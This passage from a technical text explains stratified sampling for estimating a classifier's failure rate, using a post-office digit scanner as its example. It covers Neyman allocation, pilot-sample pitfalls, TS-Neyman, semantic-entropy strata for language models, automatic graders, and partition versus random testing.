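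A fault in the equipment can also look like a change in the weights. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, using a classifier that predicts which users of a music streaming service will not renew their subscriptions. They reweighted labelled data to match the inputs in a new batch, then compared the estimated F1 score, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1, with the actual score. As a baseline, they also recorded the error from assuming the score had not changed.

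| What changed | Error with reweighting | Error assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| More users with low activity | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Activity recorded as zero for half the rows | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Reweighting worked when users really had become less active. When a simulated database fault set activity to zero, many users recorded as inactive were still active and unlikely to leave. Reweighting treated them like the inactive users in the old data, which made the estimate worse than it was without reweighting.

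At the post office, dirt on the scanner glass could put a grey streak across clear pictures and move them into the smudged stratum. That stratum's weight would rise, but the new pictures in it would not resemble the old ones. Leest and colleagues recommend identifying the fault, reproducing it on labelled data and then adjusting for any change in the population. Here, the tester would add the streak to old labelled scans and run the network again. This needs no new labels because the correct digits stay the same. A small batch of freshly labelled pictures from each stratum is the more dependable check when nobody can identify the change.

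Stored results may also come from an unrepresentative part of a stratum. If people checked only the letters that came back undelivered, the failure share among those letters is a poor estimate for the rest. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study predictions from health records where past decisions determined which outcomes anyone observed. Error estimates that corrected for both this selection and the shift in inputs were closer to the true error than estimates that corrected for only one. Their method assumes that the selection depended only on features in the data.

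### Reporting a range over plausible weights

A tester who is unsure of the weights can set a lower and an upper limit on each one and report the lowest and highest failure rates they allow. To find the highest:

1. Set every weight to its lower limit.
2. Give the remaining weight to the stratum with the highest failure rate until it reaches its upper limit.
3. Continue with the next-highest failure rate until the weights sum to 1.

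Starting from the stratum with the lowest failure rate instead gives the lower end of the range. Suppose the limits on the weights are 0.60 to 0.80 for clear pictures, 0.15 to 0.25 for faint, 0.05 to 0.12 for smudged and 0.01 to 0.04 for postmarked. The highest overall failure rate then comes from weights of 0.60, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04, and the lowest from 0.79, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.01.

| Assumption about the weights | Failure rate |
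|---|---|
| The best estimates are correct | 1.27% |
| Each weight is within its limits | 0.78% to 2.10% |
| Any weights are possible | 0.1% to 30% |

In the worst case, all the weight is on the worst stratum, meaning every letter is postmarked. This case is useful when deciding whether to sell the classifier to an office that handles only postmarked mail. For most offices the middle row is more informative, provided the tester also says where the limits came from. The range leaves out the error from testing, which should be reported with it. For example, six failures in 20 postmarked tests are compatible with a failure rate from about 12% to 54%.

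Another approach treats the weights as random. Pietrantuono and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of weights that sum to 1, and update it by adding the number of requests observed in each class to its parameters. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) allows the weights to be either fixed numbers or distributions.

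Pietrantuono and colleagues tested five language-processing web services with equal weights on every class, then ran them under randomly altered weights. The average error in the estimated failure rate was 0.0243 after the initial 500 tests and 0.0051 after 2,500 operational requests. The updated estimate also used the failures among those requests, so better weights account for only part of the improvement. When they changed the weights again by a large amount, the average error was 0.054 if they kept the whole history and 0.019 if they kept whichever amount of it best predicted the latest requests.

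With a small log, the result depends heavily on the starting distribution. Suppose a new office has logged 50 scans, of which 36 are clear, 10 faint, 4 smudged and none postmarked. Using these shares as weights gives postmarked scans zero weight and a failure rate of 0.67%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which in effect adds s imaginary inputs to the M real ones and lets them fall in any stratum. If m_h logged inputs are in stratum h, its expected weight lies between m_h/(M + s) and (m_h + s)/(M + s). With s = 2, the failure rate is 0.65% if both imaginary scans are clear and 1.8% if both are postmarked. This range covers only the choice of starting distribution and is not a confidence interval. A sample of 50 scans would miss a stratum of weight 0.05 about 8% of the time.

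When every test passes, errors in the weights of rare strata are the most dangerous. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, consider software that shuts down nuclear reactors. In their example, the software passes 3,000 tests, shared among five classes in proportion to their weights, which gives a 95% upper limit of 0.001 on its failure rate. The rarest class has a weight of 0.002, so it gets only six tests, and six passes rule out only failure rates above 39%. If the true weight of that class is 0.102, it could contribute 0.102 × 0.39 to the overall failure rate, and the upper limit rises to 0.040.

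Running 300 more tests in the rare class reduces the worst case to about 0.0023, and running 300 more in every class restores the original limit. If the tester knows only that no weight exceeds W_max, a limit of q at 95% confidence takes about 3 × W_max/q passing tests in each class. Setting W_max to 1 covers every possible set of weights and takes about 3,000 passing tests per class for q = 0.001. The inputs within each class must still be drawn at random from those that occur in use.

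### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Someone who wants letters to go astray can choose what the scanner sees. If they know only that postmarks cause trouble, they can print a fake one over every postcode, and the scanner will misread 30% of their letters. That is the worst case over all possible weights. If they also find a postmark that always makes the scanner read a 1 as a 7, they can use it every time, and the scanner will misread all of those letters. The failure rate can exceed the tester's 30% because that figure was an average over ordinary postmarks, and the adversary has no reason to choose postmarks at random from those.

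Giving attacks their own stratum does not solve this. If 1% of letters came from attackers who always succeeded, the overall failure rate would be 0.99 × 0.0127 + 0.01, or about 2.3%. But the 1% depends on how much attackers stand to gain, and it may jump once a successful attack becomes known. Attackers also change their inputs when a defence stops them, so past attacks are not a random sample of future ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore separate reliability, which testers can study under benign use, from security, which requires an analysis of the attacker. When an attacker can choose the inputs, testers need to search for failures or prove that a region contains none.

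## How to share the tests among the strata

With 1,000 tests, proportional allocation gives 700 to clear pictures, which almost never fail, and 20 to postmarked pictures, which cause nearly half of all failures. Moving tests from clear to postmarked pictures would make the estimate more precise, and the weights would keep it unbiased. The best number to move depends on the failure rates, which the tester doesn't yet know.

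### The allocation with the smallest variance

Write σ_h for the within-stratum standard deviation, √(p_h(1 − p_h)). The variance of the stratified estimate is then Σ W_h²σ_h²/n_h. If a stratum already has n_h tests, one more lowers the variance by

W_h²σ_h²/n_h − W_h²σ_h²/(n_h + 1) = W_h²σ_h² / (n_h(n_h + 1)).

Starting from proportional allocation, one more postmarked picture lowers the variance about 200 times as much as one more clear picture. The tester should keep moving tests until another test would help equally in every stratum. For large n_h the gain is close to (W_hσ_h/n_h)², so W_hσ_h/n_h must be the same everywhere. This gives **Neyman allocation**:

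n_h = n · W_hσ_h / Σ W_gσ_g, with the sum taken over all strata.

No allocation gives a lower variance than Neyman allocation. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, (Σ W_h²σ_h²/n_h) · (Σ n_h) is at least (Σ W_hσ_h)² for any choice of n_h. Since the n_h add up to n, the variance can't fall below (Σ W_hσ_h)²/n, which is the variance under Neyman allocation.

The formula rarely gives whole numbers. Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019) show in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* that you can find the best whole-number allocation by assigning tests one at a time, always to the stratum where the next test lowers the variance most. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) point out in *TS-Neyman* that this is the Huntington-Hill method, which the United States uses to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states.

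For the post office's four strata, W_hσ_h is 0.0221 for clear pictures, 0.0199 for faint, 0.0174 for smudged and 0.0092 for postmarked.

| Allocation of 1,000 tests | Clear | Faint | Smudged | Postmarked | Standard error | Tests needed to match 1,000 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 700 | 200 | 80 | 20 | 0.00327 | 852 |
| Equal | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0.00226 | 406 |
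| Neyman | 322 | 290 | 254 | 134 | 0.00217 | 376 |

Neyman allocation also gives a more precise estimate of the postmarked stratum's own failure rate, with a standard error of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for proportional sampling. When the results are reweighted for the second post office, where 10% of the mail is postmarked, the standard error is 0.0046, compared with 0.0108 for the proportional sample. However, Neyman allocation requires more sorting, because finding 134 postmarked pictures takes about 6,700 unlabelled scans.

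Fogliato and colleagues give a formula for how much Neyman allocation improves on proportional allocation. If σ̄ is the weighted average of the σ_h, the variance falls by

(1/n) Σ W_h(σ_h − σ̄)².

So the gain depends on how much the standard deviations differ, and these can be close even when the failure rates are far apart. For example, failure rates of 20% and 50% have standard deviations of 0.40 and 0.50. With two equally common strata like these, Neyman allocation lowers the variance by only about 1%. The gain is large when the network almost never fails in some strata and often fails in others, because a failure rate of 0.1% has a standard deviation of only 0.03.

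### When some tests cost more

A person can read a clear digit in five seconds, but a postmark over the digits may force them to fetch the original letter. If a test in stratum h costs c_h, the tester should compare the reduction in variance per unit of cost. Setting (W_hσ_h/n_h)²/c_h equal across strata gives

n_h ∝ W_hσ_h / √c_h,

which is also the rule that Morikawa and colleagues state for unequal costs.

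Suppose a postmarked picture takes 45 seconds to test and any other picture takes five, and the tester has 5,000 seconds. Because a postmarked picture takes nine times as long, the postmarked stratum's share of the tests is divided by three, relative to the other strata. The allocation is 254 clear, 229 faint, 201 smudged and 35 postmarked pictures, and the standard error is 0.00275. If the tester ignored the difference in time and kept to Neyman's proportions, the time would run out after about 480 tests, and the standard error would be 0.00312.

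### Why equal allocation does well here

Equal allocation requires no knowledge of the failure rates, and in the table above it is almost as good as Neyman allocation. Kumar and Raj give its variance as

(H/n) Σ W_h²σ_h².

Giving every stratum the same number of tests works well for the post office because the four values of W_hσ_h are similar. Clear pictures are 35 times as common as postmarked ones, but the standard deviation among postmarked pictures is about 14 times as large, so the two differences largely cancel. This happens when the tester has drawn small strata around the inputs that fail most.

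If the tester is wrong about which inputs fail, equal allocation can be much worse than simple random sampling. For example, if all four kinds of picture fail at the same rate, 1.27%, equal allocation has 2.15 times the variance of random sampling, because it uses a quarter of the tests on 2% of the mail.

This can happen even when the failure rates differ. Morikawa and colleagues built an artificial test population of 100,000 inputs in five strata, with weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01 and failure rates of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 35%. The rare strata fail most, but not by enough to make up for their small weights. By the formulas, proportional allocation gives 1.14 times the variance of Neyman allocation, random sampling gives 1.21 times and equal allocation gives 1.42 times.

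The ratio of the variance under equal allocation to the variance under proportional allocation is at most H times the largest weight. For the post office, this limit is 4 × 0.70 = 2.8. If all strata have the same weight, as when a tester divides inputs into five equal bands of confidence, the limit is 1 and the two allocations are identical.

### Setting the numbers from a pilot sample

Neyman allocation requires σ_h, which the tester doesn't know exactly before testing because it depends on the failure rate that the tests are supposed to measure.

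A bad guess of the failure rates affects only the precision of the estimate, and a rough guess is usually enough because the variance changes slowly near its minimum. Suppose the tester guesses failure rates of 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 10%, when the true rates are 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The tester then runs 490, 278, 173 and 59 tests in the four strata, and the standard error is 0.00237, only 9% above the best possible value.

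A guess of zero is much more harmful, and a small pilot sample can easily produce one. In Kumar and Raj's simplest method for approximating Neyman allocation, the tester labels the same number of inputs in every stratum, estimates each σ_h from the results, and divides the remaining budget by Neyman's formula. They note that a small pilot gives poor estimates of σ_h, while a large one divides most of the budget equally among the strata.

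Suppose the post office runs a pilot of 50 pictures per stratum and finds 0 failures among the clear pictures, 0 among the faint, 3 among the smudged and 15 among the postmarked. Finding no failures in the two most common strata is not unusual, and happens in 58% of such pilots. The estimated standard deviation for clear and faint pictures is then zero, so the formula assigns all 800 remaining tests to the other two strata. Clear pictures, which make up 70% of the mail, get only their 50 pilot tests, or 5% of the total.

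| How the tester uses this pilot | Clear | Faint | Smudged | Postmarked | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman's formula as it stands | 50 | 50 | 590 | 310 | 0.0043 |
| With a minimum for each stratum | 350 | 100 | 354 | 196 | 0.0026 |
| With one imaginary pass and failure added | 549 | 192 | 161 | 98 | 0.0024 |

The tester would get these standard errors by fixing the same numbers of tests in advance. Without a minimum, the allocation is worse than simple random sampling, at 0.0035.

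In the second row, every stratum gets at least half the tests it would get under proportional allocation, and never fewer than 50. If n_h is at least W_hn/2 in every stratum, the variance is guaranteed to be at most twice that of proportional allocation, whatever the failure rates are. A flat minimum such as 50 tests does not guarantee this, because 50 tests are far too few for a stratum with 70% of the inputs.

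For the third row, the tester adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each stratum's pilot results before estimating σ_h. A stratum that passed all 50 pilot tests is then treated as having a failure rate of 1/52, or about 2%, which is a reasonable precaution when the true rate could easily be that high. The imaginary results must affect only the allocation, not the estimated failure rate.

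#### The bias from reusing the pilot

Pooling the pilot with the later tests also biases the estimate downwards, because the sample sizes depend on the pilot's results. A stratum whose pilot contains no failures gets no further tests, so its estimated failure rate stays at zero. If the pilot does contain a failure, the stratum gets many more tests, which bring an estimate that was too high down towards the true rate.

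In the 58% of runs with no failures among the clear and faint pictures, the pooled estimate averages about 0.010 instead of 0.0127, and the remaining runs don't average high enough to bring the overall mean up to that figure.

The tester can avoid the bias by using the pilot to set the allocation and leaving its results out of the estimate. Alternatively, they can average separate estimates from the pilot and the later tests, as after splitting a stratum, with weights chosen before the pilot. Both methods require at least one test in every stratum after the pilot.

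### Updating the allocation after every test

A tester who gets results one at a time can also update the allocation continually. The obvious method is to estimate σ_h from the results so far and run the next test where it should lower the variance most. Yu and colleagues tried this greedy method on artificial data with ten strata, and it did worst of the methods they compared. It ran too few tests in strata that had looked uniform early on and too many in a single stratum.

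Their own method adds a margin for uncertainty. In place of the estimated variance σ̂_h² it uses

σ̂_h² + c√(log n / n_h),

where c is a constant. The margin is large when a stratum has had few tests, so a stratum with no observed failures still gets tested. Yu and colleagues prove that the resulting variance exceeds Neyman's by an amount of order H log n/n², and that no method can guarantee much less. Neyman's own variance is of order 1/n, so the excess becomes unimportant as n grows. The proof assumes that no σ_h is close to zero, which is doubtful for strata that almost never fail.

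They also tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with ten equal strata based on a classifier's confidence. It was significantly more precise than random sampling for small samples, but the difference shrank as the samples grew.

#### TS-Neyman

Morikawa and colleagues replace the fixed margin with random draws. Their algorithm, TS-Neyman, is a form of Thompson sampling, a general technique for making decisions while still learning. It works as follows:

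1. Run a few tests in each stratum, at least two.
2. For each stratum, form a probability distribution over the possible values of its variance, based on a starting assumption and the results so far.
3. Draw one value, σ̃_h², at random from each distribution.
4. Calculate W_h²σ̃_h²/(n_h(n_h + 1)) for each stratum, and run the next test where this is largest.
5. Update that stratum's distribution and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

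The distribution in step 2 is a scaled inverse chi-square distribution. It has two settings: s₀², a starting guess at the variance, and ν₀, the number of observations that the guess is worth. After n_h tests with sample variance s_h², the distribution centres roughly on

(ν₀s₀² + (n_h − 1)s_h²) / (ν₀ + n_h − 1).

With ν₀ = 2 and s₀² = 0.25, ten passes and no failures give a value of about 0.045, which is the variance of a stratum that fails about 5% of the time. The value falls gradually as more tests pass but never reaches zero. The distribution is wide when n_h is small, so the variance drawn for a stratum with few tests will sometimes be high, and that stratum will receive another test. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the shares of tests converge to Neyman's and the estimate converges to the true average.

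They compared the methods on the artificial population described above, with budgets from 100 to 2,000 tests. They repeated the comparison on a real collection of online comments, recording where a fixed classifier made mistakes. They divided the comments into five strata of roughly equal size, based on the classifier's confidence. The classifier was wrong on 31.2% of the comments in the least confident stratum and 2.1% in the most confident. The table gives each method's mean squared error divided by that of Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations.

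| Method | Artificial population | Online comments |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99 to 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.08 |
| Equal allocation | 1.36 to 1.49 | 1.01 to 1.21 |
| Pilot, then Neyman's formula | 3.8 to 37.9 | 1.3 to 15.7 |
| Greedy updating | 4.7 to 78.8 | 1.8 to 33.6 |

The last two methods did worst relative to Neyman allocation at the largest budgets, probably because a neglected stratum never gets more than its first few tests, however large the budget. With 2,000 comments, the greedy method used 1,506 labels on the least confident stratum. TS-Neyman used 695, close to the ideal 703.

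These results are strong evidence against using a tiny pilot without a safeguard, but weaker evidence that TS-Neyman is worth the extra effort. Morikawa and colleagues did not compare it with proportional allocation. On the artificial population, proportional allocation's ratio would be 1.14, the same as TS-Neyman's at its worst budget. On the comments, the strata were nearly equal in size, so equal allocation is practically the same as proportional allocation, and TS-Neyman's mean squared error was mostly 7% to 14% lower than equal allocation's.

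A larger pilot may be enough when each test gives a score instead of a pass or a failure. In another of their experiments, with continuous outcomes, greedy updating from a pilot of five or ten tests per stratum was almost as good as the ideal allocation. Continuous scores nearly always differ, so even a small pilot gives some idea of their spread. With pass-or-fail tests, ten clear pictures from the post office would all pass 99% of the time, and the pilot would then show no spread.

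Updating after every test also requires someone to label inputs one at a time. Fogliato and colleagues studied only methods that choose all the inputs at once, because organisations typically contract out the labelling and have it done in a single batch.

### Predicting the variances without labels

A tester who can predict how likely the network is to fail on each input can set the whole allocation before anyone labels an input. They average the predictions within each stratum to get a predicted failure rate q_h, and use √(q_h(1 − q_h)) in place of σ_h.

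Fogliato and colleagues tried this with CLIP on 34 tasks. They took the predictions from CLIP's own confidence, from the confidence of a larger CLIP model, or from that larger model's calibrated confidence. The counts below come from their results for each task.

| Source of the predictions | Tasks where Neyman had a larger error than random sampling | Tasks where Neyman had a smaller error than proportional |
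|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own confidence | 14 of 34 | 7 of 34 |
| Larger model's confidence | 12 of 34 | 8 of 34 |
| Larger model, calibrated | 7 of 34 | 24 of 34 |

Some of the losses were large. With the larger model's uncalibrated confidence, the mean squared error on one task was 1.55 times that of random sampling. With calibrated predictions, the worst ratio was 1.11, and several of those seven losses may be due to chance. Proportional allocation can't really be worse than random sampling with strata this large, but its measured ratio reached 1.05 on one task, so differences of a few percent are probably due to chance too.

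On Pascal VOC 2007, a set of everyday photographs, sharing the tests according to the predictions put too few in the most confident stratum, where the model made a fair number of mistakes. The same problem occurred with Li and colleagues' networks with exchanged labels. On photographs of cars, the model was reliable when confident, so moving tests away from its confident answers reduced the error substantially.

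Predictions are least reliable when the inputs differ from the training data. Fogliato and colleagues trained another classifier on photographs from wildlife cameras and tested it on images from a different distribution. On those images, Neyman allocation was generally worse than proportional allocation and often worse than random sampling. They recommend using proportional allocation by default, and Neyman allocation only when the predictions are well calibrated. Their advice seems right for a tester who has not run a pilot and sets no minimum number of tests per stratum. The *DeepSample* comparison also gives little reason to expect more from Neyman allocation, since a similar allocation mostly did no better than random sampling.

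#### Strata for a language model's answers

A language model that writes its answers in words may have no useful confidence score. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, use a smaller, cheaper model to predict which questions the larger one will find difficult. The smaller model answers each question ten times, and a program groups the answers by meaning. If a share q_c of the answers has meaning c, the **semantic entropy** of the question is

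−Σ q_c log q_c.

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, even if the wording differs. Five answers with one meaning and five with another have an entropy of 0.69. Entropy calculated from the words themselves would also count differences in phrasing, which are weak evidence of whether the model can answer correctly.

Questions with an entropy of 0 form one stratum, and the rest form four strata of equal size. For each stratum, Liu and colleagues calculate r_h, the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. They then set the number of tests by

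n_h ∝ W_h(√(r_h(1 − r_h)) + 0.75),

with at least one test in every stratum. The square root is at most 0.5, so the term in brackets lies between 0.75 and 1.25. No stratum can therefore be sampled at more than 5/3 the rate of another, apart from rounding and the one-test minimum. The result is proportional allocation with a moderate tilt towards difficult questions, and a wrong prediction can't starve a stratum.

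The comparison of allocations used a set of 3,000 academic questions, with five budgets from 50 to 800 labels and 3,000 repetitions at each budget. The strata were the same throughout. The figures are mean squared errors relative to random sampling, averaged over the five budgets.

| Allocation | Mean squared error relative to random sampling |
|---|---|
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Proportional | 91.4% |
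| Neyman with predicted variances | 83.7% |
| Neyman with the true variances | 82.8% |

With 3,000 repetitions, an average like this is uncertain by about a point, so we can't tell equal and proportional allocation apart, but the advantage of allocating by predicted variance looks real. About half of the improvement came from stratifying and half from the allocation. This comparison covers one set of questions and one pair of models. Across four sets of questions, each with its own pair of models, the whole method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling. On a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 random ones.

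Liu and colleagues also tried giving each question its own probability of selection instead of using strata. Neither version they tested beat random sampling on any of the four sets. When the smaller model was confident about a question that was hard for the larger one, that question had a low chance of selection, so it received a very large weight if the tester selected it. A few such questions could dominate the estimate. Using strata limits this problem because all questions within a stratum have the same weight.

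### Using automatic scores in the estimate

Predictions can also go into the estimate itself, as in the difference estimator. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) combines that approach with strata, for experiments whose outcomes are texts such as essays. A language model scores every text, and people score a sample to correct for the model's errors.

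For a failure rate, let q(x) be 1 if an automatic grader marks the network's answer to x as a failure and 0 if it does not. The estimate is

(average of q(x) over the whole pool) + Σ W_hē_h,

where ē_h is the average of I(x) − q(x) over the tests in stratum h. Suppose an automatic grader marks 6% of the post office assistant's 200,000 answers as failures. People check a random sample from each topic and find that the grader misses some failures. The true rate appears to be higher than the grader's by 10 percentage points for complaints, 1 for tracking, 0 for prices and 5 for everything else. The corrected estimate is

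0.06 + 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.55 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.0815.

Like the difference estimator, this estimate is unbiased as long as the grader does not learn from the human checks. Its variance depends on how much the grader's errors vary within each stratum. Mozer and colleagues show that, under proportional allocation, stratifying reduces the variance only if the grader's average error differs between strata. In the example it does, because the grader is too lenient about complaints. If the grader were equally lenient about every topic, sorting by topic would not reduce the variance, even if the assistant failed far more often on some topics than on others.

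The best allocation changes in the same way, and σ_h is now the standard deviation of I(x) − q(x). A stratum where the assistant fails half the time needs few human checks if the grader catches nearly every failure there.

Combining strata with automatic scores helps only if the two contain different information. When Fogliato and colleagues built both from the same predictions, the combined estimate was virtually no more precise than the stratified one. Inputs in a narrow band of predictions have almost the same q(x), so subtracting q(x) from their results is almost like subtracting a constant, which does not change the variance.

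#### Choosing between a better allocation and a better estimator

The choice depends largely on how rare failures are. The table compares the post office's digit classifier with an invented assistant. The assistant fails on 20% of the questions in a group that makes up two thirds of the total, and on 50% of the rest, so it fails on 30% overall. In the last row, an automatic grader misgrades 1% of the digits or 10% of the assistant's answers, equally often in each direction. All figures in the table are variances multiplied by the number of tests.

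| Method | Digits, 1.27% failures | Assistant, 30% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.0125 | 0.210 |
| Proportional allocation | 0.0107 | 0.190 |
| Neyman allocation | 0.0047 | 0.188 |
| Random sampling with an automatic grader | 0.0100 | 0.100 |

For the digits, allocation matters far more than the grader, because the strata have very different standard deviations and even a 99% accurate grader makes almost as many mistakes as the classifier it checks. For the assistant, Neyman allocation is barely better than proportional allocation, while a grader that is only 90% accurate more than halves the variance.

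Fogliato and colleagues' results with calibrated predictions show a similar contrast. On photographs of pets, the difference estimator and proportional allocation each reduced the mean squared error to about 0.4 of random sampling's, and Neyman allocation halved that to 0.20. On ImageNet, the first two methods each reduced it to 0.51 of random sampling's, and Neyman allocation reduced it only slightly further, to 0.46.

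The estimate of the overall average can have a small variance even when some strata are poorly tested. Morikawa and colleagues warn that an allocation chosen to measure only that average may give few tests to a small group of inputs that matters for safety or fairness. They advise setting a minimum number of tests for each stratum, deciding in advance which groups to report separately, and publishing the number of tests along with the uncertainty.

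## Whether partitioning finds more failures than random testing

A tester who wants to repair a network before release needs tests that fail, even if they misrepresent everyday use, because each failure gives the engineers something to investigate. Software engineers have long disagreed about whether dividing the input domain into strata helps find failures. In a 1978 book, Thayer and colleagues recommended random testing for the final testing of a program. A year later, Glenford Myers called it probably the poorest method of all in his own book. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the dispute to these two books.

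### Finding a failure and measuring the failure rate

Most of the dispute concerns one quantity, the probability that a set of tests contains at least one failure. A random input passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent random tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that they detect a failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the tester instead draws n_h random inputs from each stratum h, the detection probability is

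1 − Π (1 − p_h)^(n_h), with the product taken over all strata.

Suppose the post office can run only four tests. With the failure rates used so far (0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.30), four random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.9873⁴, or 5%. One test in each stratum finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.70, or 34%. Most of the 34% comes from the test on a postmarked picture, which fails 30% of the time. A random test has only a 1 in 50 chance of using a postmarked picture.

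Suppose the overall failure rate is still 0.0127 but every failure is among the clear pictures, which make up 70% of the mail. Their failure rate is then 0.0127/0.70, or 1.8%. Only one of the four stratified tests can fail, so stratified testing's probability of detecting a failure drops to 1.8%, while random testing's stays at 5%. Larger samples show the same contrast.

| Tests | Original failure rates | All failures among clear pictures |
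|---|---|---|
| 4 random | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 4, one per stratum | 34.2% | 1.8% |
| 100 random | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| 100, with 25 per stratum | over 99.9% | 36.7% |
| 100, proportional | 75.2% | 72.2% |

Tests that are good at finding failures can still give a poor estimate of the failure rate. The four stratified tests detect a failure 34% of the time, but the standard error of their weighted estimate is 3.6 percentage points, nearly three times the failure rate. If every stratum has the same failure rate, the two formulas give the same detection probability for any allocation, so a lopsided allocation like Li and colleagues' raises the variance of the estimate without reducing the chance of detecting a failure.

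The chance of detecting at least one failure is highest when every test is in the stratum with the highest failure rate. If all four test pictures were postmarked, they would reveal a failure 76% of the time. Chan, Chen and Tse (1997), in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing*, prove that moving tests towards strata with higher failure rates never lowers the detection probability, so the tester needs to know only the order of the rates. They still advise against testing a single stratum, because even four failures on postmarked pictures may all have the same cause, and the tests would never reveal faults that cause failures only in other strata.

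### The first simulations

Duran and Ntafos published the first well-known comparison of partition and random testing in 1984. In their model, as Hamlet and Taylor describe it, each simulated program had 25 or 50 strata with one test in each, and the probability of a random input landing in each stratum came from a uniform distribution. Each stratum had a 2% chance of having a failure rate above 98%. Otherwise, its failure rate was below 4.9%.

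Partition testing was only slightly more effective than random testing, even though these assumptions seem to favour it by making the strata nearly homogeneous. About 32 random tests were as effective as 25 stratified ones. If devising the strata takes more work than running seven extra tests, random testing finds a failure with less work.

Hamlet and Taylor reran the model in 1990 with other settings, partly because its average failure rate of about 4% is much higher than one would expect of released software. They varied the share of failing strata and how homogeneous the strata were. Random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing in every case, and homogeneity made little difference.

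The advantage of partition testing depended on how often random inputs reached the failing strata. When Hamlet and Taylor made strata with high failure rates rarer in use, the detection probability in one set of runs was 0.71 for partition testing and 0.48 for random testing. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage by testing more heavily where failures occur, which requires some idea of where to look. They therefore proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on parts of a program that engineers have reason to distrust, such as a routine with a history of failures or one written by the least experienced programmer.

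They were more critical of using stratified tests to gain confidence. They argue that if one test from each of 100 strata passes, the tester can be highly confident only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. To show with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses, the tester needs about 4.6 million random tests without a failure.

### An allocation that never does worse

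In 1991 Weyuker and Jeng analyzed the two detection formulas mathematically instead of using simulations. Chen and colleagues report that Weyuker and Jeng found partition testing can be better than random testing, equal to it or much worse. It is never worse if all the strata have the same size and receive the same number of tests.

Few natural partitions have strata of equal size. Chen and Yu generalised the analysis in *On the relationship between partition and random testing* (1994). Their work led to the rule that proportional allocation never has a lower detection probability than random testing, whatever the sizes of the strata.

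The proof takes a few lines. Under proportional allocation n_h = W_h n, so all the stratified tests pass with probability Π (1 − p_h)^(W_h n). The logarithm of this probability is n Σ W_h log(1 − p_h). Because the logarithm is a concave function, a weighted average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the weighted average:

Σ W_h log(1 − p_h) ≤ log(Σ W_h(1 − p_h)) = log(1 − p).

Multiplying by n and undoing the logarithms gives

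Π (1 − p_h)^(W_h n) ≤ (1 − p)^n.

The probability that all the stratified tests pass is therefore no higher than the probability that all the random tests pass. The two are equal only if every stratum has the same failure rate. If some stratum always fails, the logarithm of its pass rate is undefined, but any test in that stratum then detects a failure, so the result still holds.

Chen and Yu assume that all inputs are equally likely and allocate tests to each stratum in proportion to its size. The proof above uses stratum weights instead of sizes, so it applies to inputs drawn from the operational profile.

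Chen and Yu later proved that no other allocation has this guarantee for every program. To see why, suppose stratum h receives n_h tests, fewer than W_h n. If all the failures are in that stratum and they are rare enough, random testing detects one with probability close to np. Stratified testing detects one with probability close to n_h p/W_h, which is smaller.

The guarantee is useful, but it brings only a limited improvement. The expected number of failures under proportional allocation is Σ W_h n p_h = np, the same as under random testing, so detection improves only because those failures are spread over more runs. The detection probability can't exceed np or 1, and random testing reaches at least 1 − e^(−np), so proportional allocation can raise the chance of detection by at most 58% relative to random testing. It comes close to this limit when there are many equal strata with one test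 in each, and the failing inputs make up exactly one stratum. The stratified tests are then certain to find a failure, while random tests find one about 63% of the time.

Measured gains are smaller. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on published programs with inserted errors, in which testers divided the domain into n equal strata and ran one test in each. This improved effectiveness by 7.5% on average and by 27% at most.

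#### When the numbers do not divide evenly

The proof requires every W_h n to be a whole number. For the post office, the smallest total that works is 50 tests, divided into 35, 10, 4 and 1. If the total doesn't divide evenly, the tester has to round, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Chan and colleagues give an example with ten tests and two strata that hold 64% and 36% of the inputs. Proportional allocation would assign 6.4 and 3.6 tests, so the tester must choose between 6 and 4 or 7 and 3. Suppose that only one of the strata contains failures, and that it fails on 10% of its inputs:

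| Where the failures are | Random | 6 and 4 | 7 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger stratum | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Smaller stratum | 31% | 34% | 27% |

Each way of rounding does worse than random testing in one of the two cases. The difference is small here, but it grows when a partition has many small strata, because each of them needs at least one test to be covered. One test may be far more than a small stratum's share, and it leaves fewer tests for the larger strata.

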